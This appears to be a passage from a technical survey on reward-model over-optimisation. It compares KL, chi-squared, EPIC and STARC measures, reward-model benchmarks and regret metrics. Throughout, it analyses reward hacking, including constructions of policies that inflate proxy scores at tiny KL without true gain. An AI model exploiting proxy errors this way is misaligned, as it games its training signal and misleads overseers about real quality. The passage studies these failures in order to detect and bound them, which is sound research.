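Within one method, KL was a good measure of how hard the proxy had been optimised. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold scores held up under more optimisation. Many developers subtract a multiple of KL from the reward during training to keep the policy near its baseline. In these experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on training settings.

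The logarithmic form also fits some methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, replaced the gold score with the share of comparisons won, as judged by GPT-4. The logarithmic form's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

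KL measured from the original baseline becomes harder to interpret if the team retrains the proxy along the way. Suppose it covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh proxy each time. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

In the invented example, using four rounds instead of one would add about 1.5 to the gold score at 55 nats. The benefit cannot keep growing as k rises, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail for very short rounds. A team that retrains its proxy should record the current policy's distance from both the original policy and the policy at the last retraining.

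### How much optimisation the data can support

A proxy trained on more human judgements should withstand more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt. If the team has M comparisons and allows K nats of KL, the average gain over the baseline is at most

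σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The KL budget sets the first limit. Raising the average of a normal distribution by Δ takes at least Δ²/2σ² nats, so K nats can raise it by at most σ√(2K). The data set the second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and they provide no information about any others. At best, the policy finds the highest of those answers, and the highest of N normal draws is roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average.

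Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget near log(pM). If we set p = 1 for simplicity, the second limit takes over at about 7.6 nats for 1,000 comparisons and 12.2 nats for 100,000. A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling on the gain by only about a quarter, from 3.9σ to 4.9σ.

They tested the effect of the number of comparisons, M, by varying it from 600 to 300,000, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each proxy they ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, but √(log M) fitted better for the larger proxies. The pattern largely held when random noise changed about a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with an idealised form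 of reinforcement learning.

The experiments support the predicted height of the peak more than the advice about the budget. They used gold scores to find each peak, which a team with a real product lacks, and p is hard to measure. The theoretical ceiling also levels off instead of falling, so it does not show where damage begins. It is still useful for checking whether a team plans to optimise too hard, since ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 extra nats.

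### Why training steps are a poor axis

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges reasoned before choosing the better of two stories, and others answered at once. The reference judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit users' votes. The researchers used its choices to calculate Elo ratings, as used in chess, for the writing models at every tenth training step.

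When the same reasoning judge served as the proxy, larger writing models peaked earlier. A model with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130 and one with 4 billion around step 320, while the two smallest peaked at about step 460, near the end of the record. A rule to stop at step 300 would therefore stop the largest model far too late and the smallest too early. The researchers did not establish why the larger models peaked sooner.

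The choice of training step can also reverse a comparison between proxies. In one experiment, a writing model trained with a purpose-trained reasoning judge reached 803 Elo, then fell to 501 by step 460. A writing model trained with an off-the-shelf version of the judge peaked lower but scored 542 at step 460. A team that looked only at that step would choose the off-the-shelf judge and miss the much better model from earlier in the other run.

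A proxy's accuracy before optimisation does not predict where the peak will be either. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference judge on fixed pairs of stories more often than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered at once produced writing models with higher peaks. Those models also lost an average of only 60 Elo from peak to final rating, compared with 130 for the models trained with reasoning judges. The reference judge may have favoured them, because it also answered without reasoning and came from the same model family. When a different judge compared outputs from two of the settings, it preferred theirs in only 42 of 80 cases, too few to show whether they were better.

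The researchers could not use KL to put the runs on a common scale because software had smoothed some of the stored values, a few of which were negative, which is impossible for a true KL. Redrawing a curve later requires saving the raw KL with each version of the model.

### When a small KL hides a large failure

KL can be misleading even when a team records it correctly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average proxy score at a KL arbitrarily close to zero, with no more true value than the baseline. Errors are heavy-tailed when the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential.

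One can build such a policy by slightly raising the total probability of outputs that score above a very high threshold t, from q to α. If α is small but much larger than q, the KL divergence is about α · log(α/q). Suppose q is 1/t² under the baseline and α is 10/t under the optimised policy.

| Score t | Baseline chance q | Optimised chance α | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0.09 |
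| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.0014 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.001% | 0.00016 |

In all three rows, the average proxy score rises by more than 10. Users receive the same kind of output as before at least 99% of the time, so the true objective hardly changes. The KL shrinks as the error becomes more extreme, and it is always below the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. If the proxy scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a KL of at least 50 nats.

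*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on the same problem, explains the difference by considering how an extremely high score is likely to arise. When the true value and the error are both normally distributed, very large values of either are so rare that such a score most likely combines a fairly good output with a fairly large error. When the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, the score most likely comes from an ordinary output with one enormous error.

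El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied selection when the proxy's error follows a power law, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls as a fixed power of x. When the true objective was evenly spread between 0 and 1, mild selection raised its average, but stronger selection brought it back to the level without selection. They suggest √(1/ρ² − 1) as a rough lower limit on the share selected, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true objective before selection. A correlation of 0.9 allows selection of about the top half (0.7 nats), and 0.99 allows the top 14% (2 nats). Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. This limit is too strict for many proxies. With normal errors, the true objective doesn't fall back as selection increases. When the true objective also followed a power law, the harm began only under much stronger selection.

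Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using random text and ordinary model output. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, and none of the tests gave clear evidence of a heavy tail. They also searched for text with unusually high reward. A policy that produced the best text from this search in 1% of its outputs would move 13.35 nats from the baseline and gain only about 0.026 in reward. They could search only a tiny part of all possible text, and they expect that some future reward signals may be heavy-tailed.

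Their theorem also proves only that the harmful policies exist, not that training will find them. They think the danger is greater when developers hold KL near a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its proxy score by making rare errors more extreme. Light tails do not guarantee safety either. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. The scores probably fell because the errors were not independent of true quality.

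A simple check is to calculate how much of the gain in average proxy score comes from the top 1% of outputs. In the example above, nearly all of it does. When the gain is that concentrated, people should read those outputs before treating a low KL as reassuring.

### Chi-squared divergence and the base policy

Chi-squared divergence, written χ², reacts much more strongly to outputs that were rare under the baseline. It is

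χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · (π(x)/π₀(x) − 1).

An output that has become 1,000 times likelier counts as 999 in the χ² average but as log 1,000, or 6.9, in the KL average. In the heavy-tailed example, χ² is about 100 in every row, while KL falls almost to zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues use χ² divergence to bound the damage that optimising a proxy can do. They count a policy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than the base policy, so a lower bound on the gain in true reward rules out hacking if the bound is zero or higher.

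Standardise the true reward T and the proxy P so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation there. The proxy can then be written as

P = rT + √(1 − r²) · Z,

where Z is the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward under the base policy, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Optimisation may increase Z instead of T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, however, the average of Z cannot rise by more than √χ². Rearranging gives their bound:

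gain in T ≥ (1/r) · (gain in P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

If the proxy and the true reward had a correlation of 0.8 before optimisation and the proxy has since risen by 1.5 standard deviations, a χ² of 4 means that the true reward must have risen by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the bound is −0.375, so the policy may be hacking the reward or doing well. A correlation from before optimisation is weak evidence by itself, but together with χ² it can rule out a fall in the true reward below the baseline.

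For best-of-n, the same density gives χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the proxy scores for a prompt are normally distributed, we can calculate how strong the correlation must be for the bound to guarantee any improvement.

| n | KL (nats) | χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 4.3 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 31 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 0.99 |

The requirement is strict because the bound holds even for the worst possible errors. If the errors were independent and normal, any positive correlation would be enough for the true objective to rise. The table still shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as optimisation pressure increases.

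For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by their occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each situation and what it does there, giving later steps less weight. In one of their simulations, a program gives insulin to people with diabetes, using a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The optimised program gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy in any given situation, so their actions looked similar. But these small differences added up, and blood glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no measure based on actions alone can give a general guarantee like theirs.

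They tested a penalty based on each measure in five settings. The table gives the median true reward across five runs at the best penalty strength, and higher values are better.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, situations and actions | χ², situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
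| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In the insulin simulation, most of the improvement came from comparing situations as well as actions, and replacing KL with χ² added little. Switching to χ² mattered more for the tomato-watering robot. In the chatbot test, each answer counts as a single action, so comparing situations makes no difference, and the small advantage of χ² is within the variation between runs. In the pandemic simulation, KL did slightly better than χ² when the researchers compared situations alone. They also used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, whereas a real team would have to use its reference measure.

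Occupancy measures are harder to work with than action probabilities. The researchers had to train a separate network to distinguish the base policy's behaviour from the optimised policy's, then estimate the divergence from its output. Estimates of χ² are also unstable under high optimisation pressure, because a few very rare outputs can dominate the average.

### Choosing an axis

| Setting | Suitable axis | Main weakness |
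|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several outputs | KL calculated from n | Too high when there are few distinct answers |
| Repeated training with one method and one baseline | √KL | Not comparable across methods, and can miss rare, extreme errors |
| Comparing optimisation methods | Proxy score | Points bunch together near the maximum, and the scale changes if the proxy does |
| Systems that act over many steps | χ² between situations and actions visited | Hard to estimate, especially far from the baseline |

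The news site shows the weakness of putting the proxy score on a graph's horizontal axis. Between points 3 and 5, the proxy rises by only 0.09, about 15% of its total increase, while the utility of the people written about falls from 0.30 to 0. The graph would squeeze that entire loss into a narrow strip at its right-hand edge, where a team might take few readings.

No axis has a safe limit that is known in advance. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, for general-purpose AI, nobody can predict the point at which optimising a proxy starts to damage the true objective. Gao and colleagues did predict gold scores well beyond their original data, but only for further optimisation in the same experiment, and only after fitting the curve to many gold scores. A team with a new proxy has to take reference readings at several levels of optimisation pressure. If it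 records the KL, proxy score and step number with each reading, it can plot the curve on a different axis later.

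## Measuring the distance between the proxy and the true objective

Comparing the proxy with the true objective before optimisation is cheaper than plotting the over-optimisation curve, because a team can discard a bad proxy without optimising it. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call a full training run the gold standard for judging a reward model, but find it prohibitively expensive.

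A trial run can also make a bad proxy look good. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned proxy ranks C second. The program correctly goes to A in testing, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. A trial run can also make a good proxy look bad if the training goes wrong.

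Three measures compare the two objectives directly. Squared error is the average squared difference between the proxy score and the true score. Correlation measures how closely the two scores rise and fall together. Preference accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the proxy gives the higher score to the option people prefer.

### Why raw distance misleads

The news site's true objective, a + b + c, weights its three groups (1, 1, 1), while its proxy, a + b, weights them (1, 1, 0). The straight-line distance between the two sets of weights is 1. The table compares this proxy with two others.

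| Candidate proxy | Raw distance from a + b + c | Distance after rescaling | Ranking of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a + 10b + 10c | 15.6 | 0 | Identical |
| −0.1a − 0.1b − 0.1c | 1.9 | 1 | Exactly reversed |
| a + b | 1.0 | 0.30 | Partly the same |

Raw distance and squared error can both rank a perfect proxy last, far behind one that would make the program pursue the worst outcomes. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that there is no limit to how misleading raw distance can be. Multiplying a reward by a large positive number can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing any decision, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs can be arbitrarily close even though they rank all outcomes in opposite order.

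The third column corrects for scale by dividing each set of weights by its length and halving the distance between the results. The corrected distance runs from 0 to 1. The proxies a + c and b + c would also score 0.30, so even this distance does not show which group a proxy leaves out.

### Other differences that change no decision

When a program acts over many steps, the proxy and the true objective can differ in scale and in other ways that do not matter. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. (From here on, a and s no longer refer to the readers' utility.) A policy's value is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

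Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns a number to every state. After discounting, the amount added when the program enters a state cancels the amount subtracted when it leaves. Over an endless run, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the program's actions.

S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1. Changing the reward for a transition that can never happen also counts as S′-redistribution.

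Only these two changes and multiplication by a positive number leave the ranking of all policies intact, according to a theorem that Skalse and Abate (2024) use in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. A measure that reacts to any of them will show a difference between objectives that rank all policies the same way.

Step-by-step correlation between rewards can also miss differences that change how policies rank. Suppose two reward functions share a very large shaping term, which does not affect the ranking, and their remaining terms are small and exactly opposite. Their rewards correlate almost perfectly, yet they rank every pair of policies in opposite orders.

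### How EPIC and STARC remove them

Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The calculation has three steps.

1. Remove the shaping. Choose a distribution over states and one over actions, draw S, S′ and A from them independently, and replace each reward function with

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

A higher Φ(s) lowers R(s, a, s′) and raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The other two terms cancel the effect of Φ(s′) and any constant. The next step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen set of transitions, because correlation ignores scale. The distance is then D = √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation.

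STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that also removes S′-redistribution. To calculate one of them:

1. Choose any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and let V(s) be its expected future reward from state s. Replace each reward function with

   C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

   where S′ now comes from the real environment. This shows how much better action a is than the fixed policy's average choice in the same state. Averaging over S′ removes the redistribution, and the V terms remove the shaping.
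2. Divide the result by its size, for example the square root of its sum of squares, to remove scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two results. Skalse and Abate halve it so that it lies between 0 and 1.

STARC's first step requires a team to know the environment or at least be able to sample from it, whereas EPIC requires only the two reward functions and the chosen distributions.

### Soundness and completeness

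We can judge a measure of the distance between the proxy and the true objective by comparing it with regret, the true value lost by following the proxy. Let J_G(π) and J_M(π) be the value of policy π under the true objective and the proxy. Suppose someone switches from policy π₁ to π₂ because J_M(π₂) ≥ J_M(π₁). The switch loses J_G(π₁) − J_G(π₂) of true value, which is at most W, the gap between the best and worst possible J_G.

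Skalse and colleagues call a distance D sound if there is a constant U such that, for every pair of objectives and every switch of this kind,

J_G(π₁) − J_G(π₂) ≤ U · W · D(G, M).

A small distance then guarantees low worst-case regret. D is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for every pair of objectives, at least one such switch loses L · W · D(G, M) or more. Low worst-case regret then guarantees a small distance, so the measure does not reject safe proxies.

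| Measure | Sound? | Complete? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance, squared error | No | No | Depend on scale |
| Correlation of rewards step by step | No | No | Affected by shaping |
| Preference accuracy | No | No | Ignores how much is at stake in each pair |
| EPIC | No | No | Affected by S′-redistribution |
| STARC | Yes | Yes | Removes all three irrelevant differences |

Preference accuracy is an incomplete measure because a proxy can misrank thousands of nearly equal pairs and do almost no harm. EPIC gives an upper bound on regret, but the bound grows with the overall size of the rewards, including parts that affect no decision. If those parts are large, the bound may exceed the largest possible regret.

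Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can be complete across all environments, because where actions have no effect, regret is zero whatever the proxy. STARC avoids this by measuring the distance within one environment, so a team must recalculate it if the environment changes. The proofs also assume finite numbers of states and actions.

STARC's advantage over EPIC also appears in experiments, though it is smaller. Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, compared with 0.856 for the matching STARC distance. The formula used for size and distance also mattered, and one poor choice cut the correlation for a variant of EPIC to 0.052.

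In one experiment, a STARC distance was estimated by sampling in a simulated robot arm with continuous movement. A reward and a shaped copy of itself should be at distance 0, but the estimate was about 0.90, compared with 1.71 for a reward and its opposite. The order was right, so such estimates can rank proxies, but an estimate with this much upward error is a poor guide to the actual regret.

Both EPIC and STARC also require the true reward function, which few teams have. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a good reference R instead, because both distances obey the triangle inequality,

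D(M, G) ≤ D(M, R) + D(R, G).

If the proxy is 0.05 from the reference and the reference is at most 0.10 from the true objective, the proxy is at most 0.15 from the true objective. The 0.10 bound usually has to come from judgement.

### A proxy that is right on 999 of 1,000 actions

Suppose that a program faces the same choice between 1,000 actions again and again. Their true values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The proxy is exactly right about 999 of them, but it gives the worst action, worth 0, a score of 2. A test that covers every action once produces these results:

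| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average error | 0.002 |
| Average squared error | 0.004 |
| Correlation | 0.976 |
| Preference accuracy over all pairs | 99.8% |
| EPIC or STARC distance | 0.11 |
| Regret after full optimisation | 1.0, the whole range |

The optimiser picks only the action with the highest proxy score, which is the worst one, but every measure above the last row averages over all the actions.

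STARC is sound, which means that the loss from optimising the proxy, as a fraction of the true objective's range, is at most a constant U times the distance. But U can be large. Optimising a proxy that ranks an action worth 0.9 just above the best one, worth 1, loses a tenth of the range at a distance of 0.005, so U must be at least 18 here. U tends to grow with the number of actions. With U this large, a distance of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 does not rule out losing the whole range.

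Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) address the general problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. For a single choice like this one, it is easy to derive when low error protects against regret.

Suppose that every action has a probability of at least p in the test data and that the average error is ε. The optimiser can prefer a bad action to the best one only if the proxy's errors on those two actions add up to at least the regret. Both errors enter the average with a weight of at least p, so p · regret ≤ ε, or

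regret ≤ ε/p.

For any fixed data set that covers every action, a small enough error therefore guarantees low regret. In the example, p is 0.001, so an average error below 0.0001 would keep regret below 0.1.

The guarantee disappears if the error is fixed and the data can vary. If an action would lose an amount ℓ and has probability q in the data, a proxy can overrate it by slightly more than ℓ, enough to make it the top choice, while the average error is only about qℓ. If ℓ is 2 and the baseline takes the bad action once in a million times, the average error on test data from the baseline would be about 0.000002, and the optimiser would still choose that action every time.

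The regret bound for EPIC has a similar condition. It contains a factor K, which must be large enough that no transition is more than K times as likely under the optimised policies as in the test data. In the example, K is at least 1,000 if the data cover all actions evenly and at least a million if they come from that baseline.

For language models, p is practically zero. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of 100 tokens, and no test set covers more than a tiny fraction of them. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, add that the reward model has to extrapolate more and more as training proceeds.

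### Does preference accuracy predict results?

Accuracy may still be useful if the worst case is rare. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this with ten reward models, trained with different shares of their labels reversed. Each model in turn served as the true objective for the other nine, giving 90 pairs. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of preferred and rejected answers, then optimised a language model with 8 billion parameters against each reward model. For each pair, they divided the gain in true reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the true reward directly.

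The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.753 for best-of-n sampling and 0.610 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different results. Optimisation caused almost no fall in true reward when one model was the true objective, but a noticeable fall for nearly every proxy when another was. The 90 pairs come from only ten models, all trained on versions of the same data, so they carry less information than 90 independent comparisons would.

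If the proxy's errors were normal and independent of the true reward, accuracy would be all that a team needed. For a correlation r between proxy and true reward, a standard result for normal variables gives

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

and r² is the true gain for each extra point on the proxy. An accuracy of 75% would mean that half of any proxy gain is real, and 90% would mean about nine-tenths. Wen, Lou and colleagues found reward models that departed from this relationship, which suggests that their errors were not all of this harmless kind.

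The choice of test prompts also affects how well accuracy predicts results. For best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with mathematics results, but the correlation was only 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other kinds of prompt. After PPO, even accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with mathematics results.

How informative a test was also depended on the quality of the answers it compared. For best-of-n, the most informative tests compared middling answers with poor ones, while for PPO they compared very good answers with middling ones. This is probably because PPO pushes the policy further toward high scores, so the proxy then has to distinguish between good answers.

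### Best-of-n, PPO and the origin of the reward model

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They ranked 113 reward models and used each to choose the best of 16 answers on seven other tests. The correlation between benchmark score and average result on those tests was 0.87. However, best-of-16 is mild optimisation, at about 1.8 nats of KL divergence.

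They then used 17 of the reward models for PPO. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and a comparable model trained directly on preferences averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave worse results, but all the suitable ones that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark raised the language model's average to roughly the same level, near 60.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they had a different origin from the language model, which Malik and colleagues describe as an on-policy or off-policy factor. Their language model was Tulu 3, and reward models built from Tulu generally worked well. Those built from Llama 3.1 Instruct scored higher on the benchmark but often failed to improve Tulu, although both families descend from the same Llama base model. Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained on different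 prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of using the high scorer itself.

The reported results cover only the best version from each PPO run, so they show how high performance rose but not how far it fell afterwards. Two reward models that produce the same peak performance could carry very different risks for a team that trains too long.

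### Scoring the degree of over-optimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to measure that risk directly. For each of 14 reward models, they ran best-of-n on 500 mathematics problems with n up to 1,024 and fitted the parabola of Gao and colleagues to both the true score, f, and the proxy score, g. Their degree of over-optimisation is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one,

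∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx,

where x is √KL and k is the largest value tested. Zero means that the curves coincide.

Suppose the true score follows the invented best-of-n curve from the previous section, f(x) = x(0.6 − 0.1x), and the proxy follows g(x) = x(0.6 − 0.02x). Up to the peak of f at x = 3, the area between the curves is 0.72 and the area under f is 1.8, so the degree is 0.4. Up to x = 6, where the true score is back at the baseline, the degree is 5.76/3.6, or 1.6. The degree is therefore well above zero before the true objective starts to fall. Despite its name, it measures how much the proxy misstates the gain, which is broader than over-optimisation as defined here. It also depends on putting both scores on a common scale.

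The degree predicted later results well. Across the 14 reward models, it explained more than 70% of the variation after PPO (r² above 0.7). But it required more than 500,000 generated answers for each reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that would give similar rankings. They compared 16 designs, including these:

| Correct answers per problem | Wrong answers per problem | r² with the degree |
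|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from the same early GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Three styles of one answer | Three styles of one answer | 0.41 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.89 |

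The first row describes the design of the mathematics questions in the original RewardBench. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of the rewritten ones, and the wrong answers were usually longer. A reward model could therefore score well by preferring short answers. Drawing answers from several models helped much more than rewording a single answer.

The benchmark design that best tracked the degree was not the best predictor of PPO results. One design had an r² near 0.9 for the degree but 0.74 for PPO results, while another had an r² above 0.83 for PPO results. Kim and colleagues interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law and recommend using the degree to check a benchmark, not as a target for its design. With 14 reward models, though, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

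### Screening proxies

All of these measures take less compute than repeated training. They are good enough to reject weak proxies early, but much less reliable for choosing between strong ones. Malik and colleagues describe good accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good results from reinforcement learning.

The experiments suggest that a useful screening test has prompts similar to those the system will face, several answers per prompt from several models, and correct and incorrect answers that are similar in length and style. If the team plans to optimise heavily, the test should also include many comparisons between good answers.

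The most valuable addition is a check on the answers that the proxy scores highest. In the example with 1,000 actions, a random test of 300 would include the overrated action only 30% of the time, but sorting the actions by proxy score and checking the top one would always find it. For a language model, a team can generate a large number of answers, rank them with the proxy and send the top few to experts. This check finds only errors that the current model can produce, and training may lead the model to others.

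A distance also doesn't show how hard the proxy has been optimised. The news site's proxy is just as far from the true objective at point 2, where every group has gained, as at point 5, where one group has nothing.

A larger random test also cannot show that a proxy is safe to optimise hard. If a proxy makes no errors in 3,000 random tests, a team can be 95% confident that it is wrong in no more than about one case in 1,000, but that error rate was enough to lose everything in the example above.

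## Measuring how much of the true objective was lost

The news site's proxy is equally far from the true objective at all five points, yet some of those points are much better than others. To compare them, the operators need a utility-based measure, which quantifies how much of the true objective was gained or lost. They can use three such measures, each to answer a different question.

| Measure | Calculation | Question |
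|---|---|---|
| Change against baseline | Final value − baseline value | Was optimising worth it? |
| Drop from peak | Best value reached − final value | Did it go too far? |
| Regret | Best attainable value − final value | How much was left unattained? |

Again, a, b and c are the utilities of the readers, the publishers and the people written about, and the true objective is their total. The highest total the limit allows is √3, or about 1.73, which is reached when each group has a utility of 0.577.

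| Point | Proxy | Total | Change against baseline | Drop from peak so far | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.65 | +0.35 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 1.62 | +0.32 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 1.50 | +0.20 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.41 | +0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

A before-and-after comparison uses only the totals 1.30 and 1.41, so it shows a real gain but misses the fall in between. The total had risen by 0.35 by point 2, and the program then lost two-thirds of that gain while the proxy kept rising.

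Regret also fails to show the fall, because change and regret always add up to 0.43, the gap between the baseline and the best attainable total. If you know that gap, you can calculate either one from the other. Only the drop from peak requires readings between the start and the end. It also splits the regret of 0.32 at point 5 into two parts. Stopping at point 2 would have avoided 0.24 of it. The program did not gain the other 0.08 at any of the five points, so gaining it would have required a different proxy or a different way of optimising.

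### Errors in the three measures

A before-and-after comparison isolates the program's effect only if nothing else changed the total in the meantime. If a bitter election campaign lowered the total by 0.15 while the program was running, the comparison would show a loss of 0.04, although the program had added 0.11. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes this as a difficult problem of causal attribution. Keeping the baseline system running for a random share of visitors removes much of the problem.

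The measured drop from the peak is biased upward because the peak is the highest of several noisy scores. A team may therefore record a drop that never happened. The team can avoid this bias by using half of its reference questions to find the peak and the other half to measure the drop.

To calculate regret, a team needs the best attainable value, which it can rarely work out except in small simulations. Instead, it can optimise the reference measure directly in a separate experiment and use the result as a stand-in. A better value may exist, so this tends to understate regret.

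*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true objective can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. If it only declines, the baseline is the peak, so the drop from the peak equals the loss against the baseline. If the total falls from 1.30 to 1.10 and then recovers to 1.40, the final drop from the peak is zero and the change from the baseline is positive, even though the site served people worse in between.

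*Better Call Reward* uses "regret gap" to mean a different quantity, the proxy's gain since the start minus the true gain, scaled so that the two match early in training. If the news site used points 1 and 2 for the scaling, the gap would be 0 at point 2 and 0.52 at point 5. The gap also grows when the true objective is still rising but more slowly than the proxy, so it can be positive even when nothing has been lost.

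### How the weights change the result

The totals so far weight every group equally. If the operators give the people written about a weight of 0.2, the totals become 0.90, 1.21, 1.38, 1.42 and 1.41. The peak moves to point 4, and the final drop is under 0.01. These people still go from 0.55 to zero, but their loss has little effect on the total.

| Weight on c | Peak | Change against baseline | Drop from peak | Regret |
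|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Point 4 | +0.51 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | Point 3 | +0.36 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1 | Point 2 | +0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 2 | Point 2 | −0.39 | 0.79 | 1.04 |

For a weight w, the regret at point 5 is √(2 + w²) − √2, or roughly 0.35w² when w is small. Halving a small weight therefore cuts the measured regret to about a quarter.

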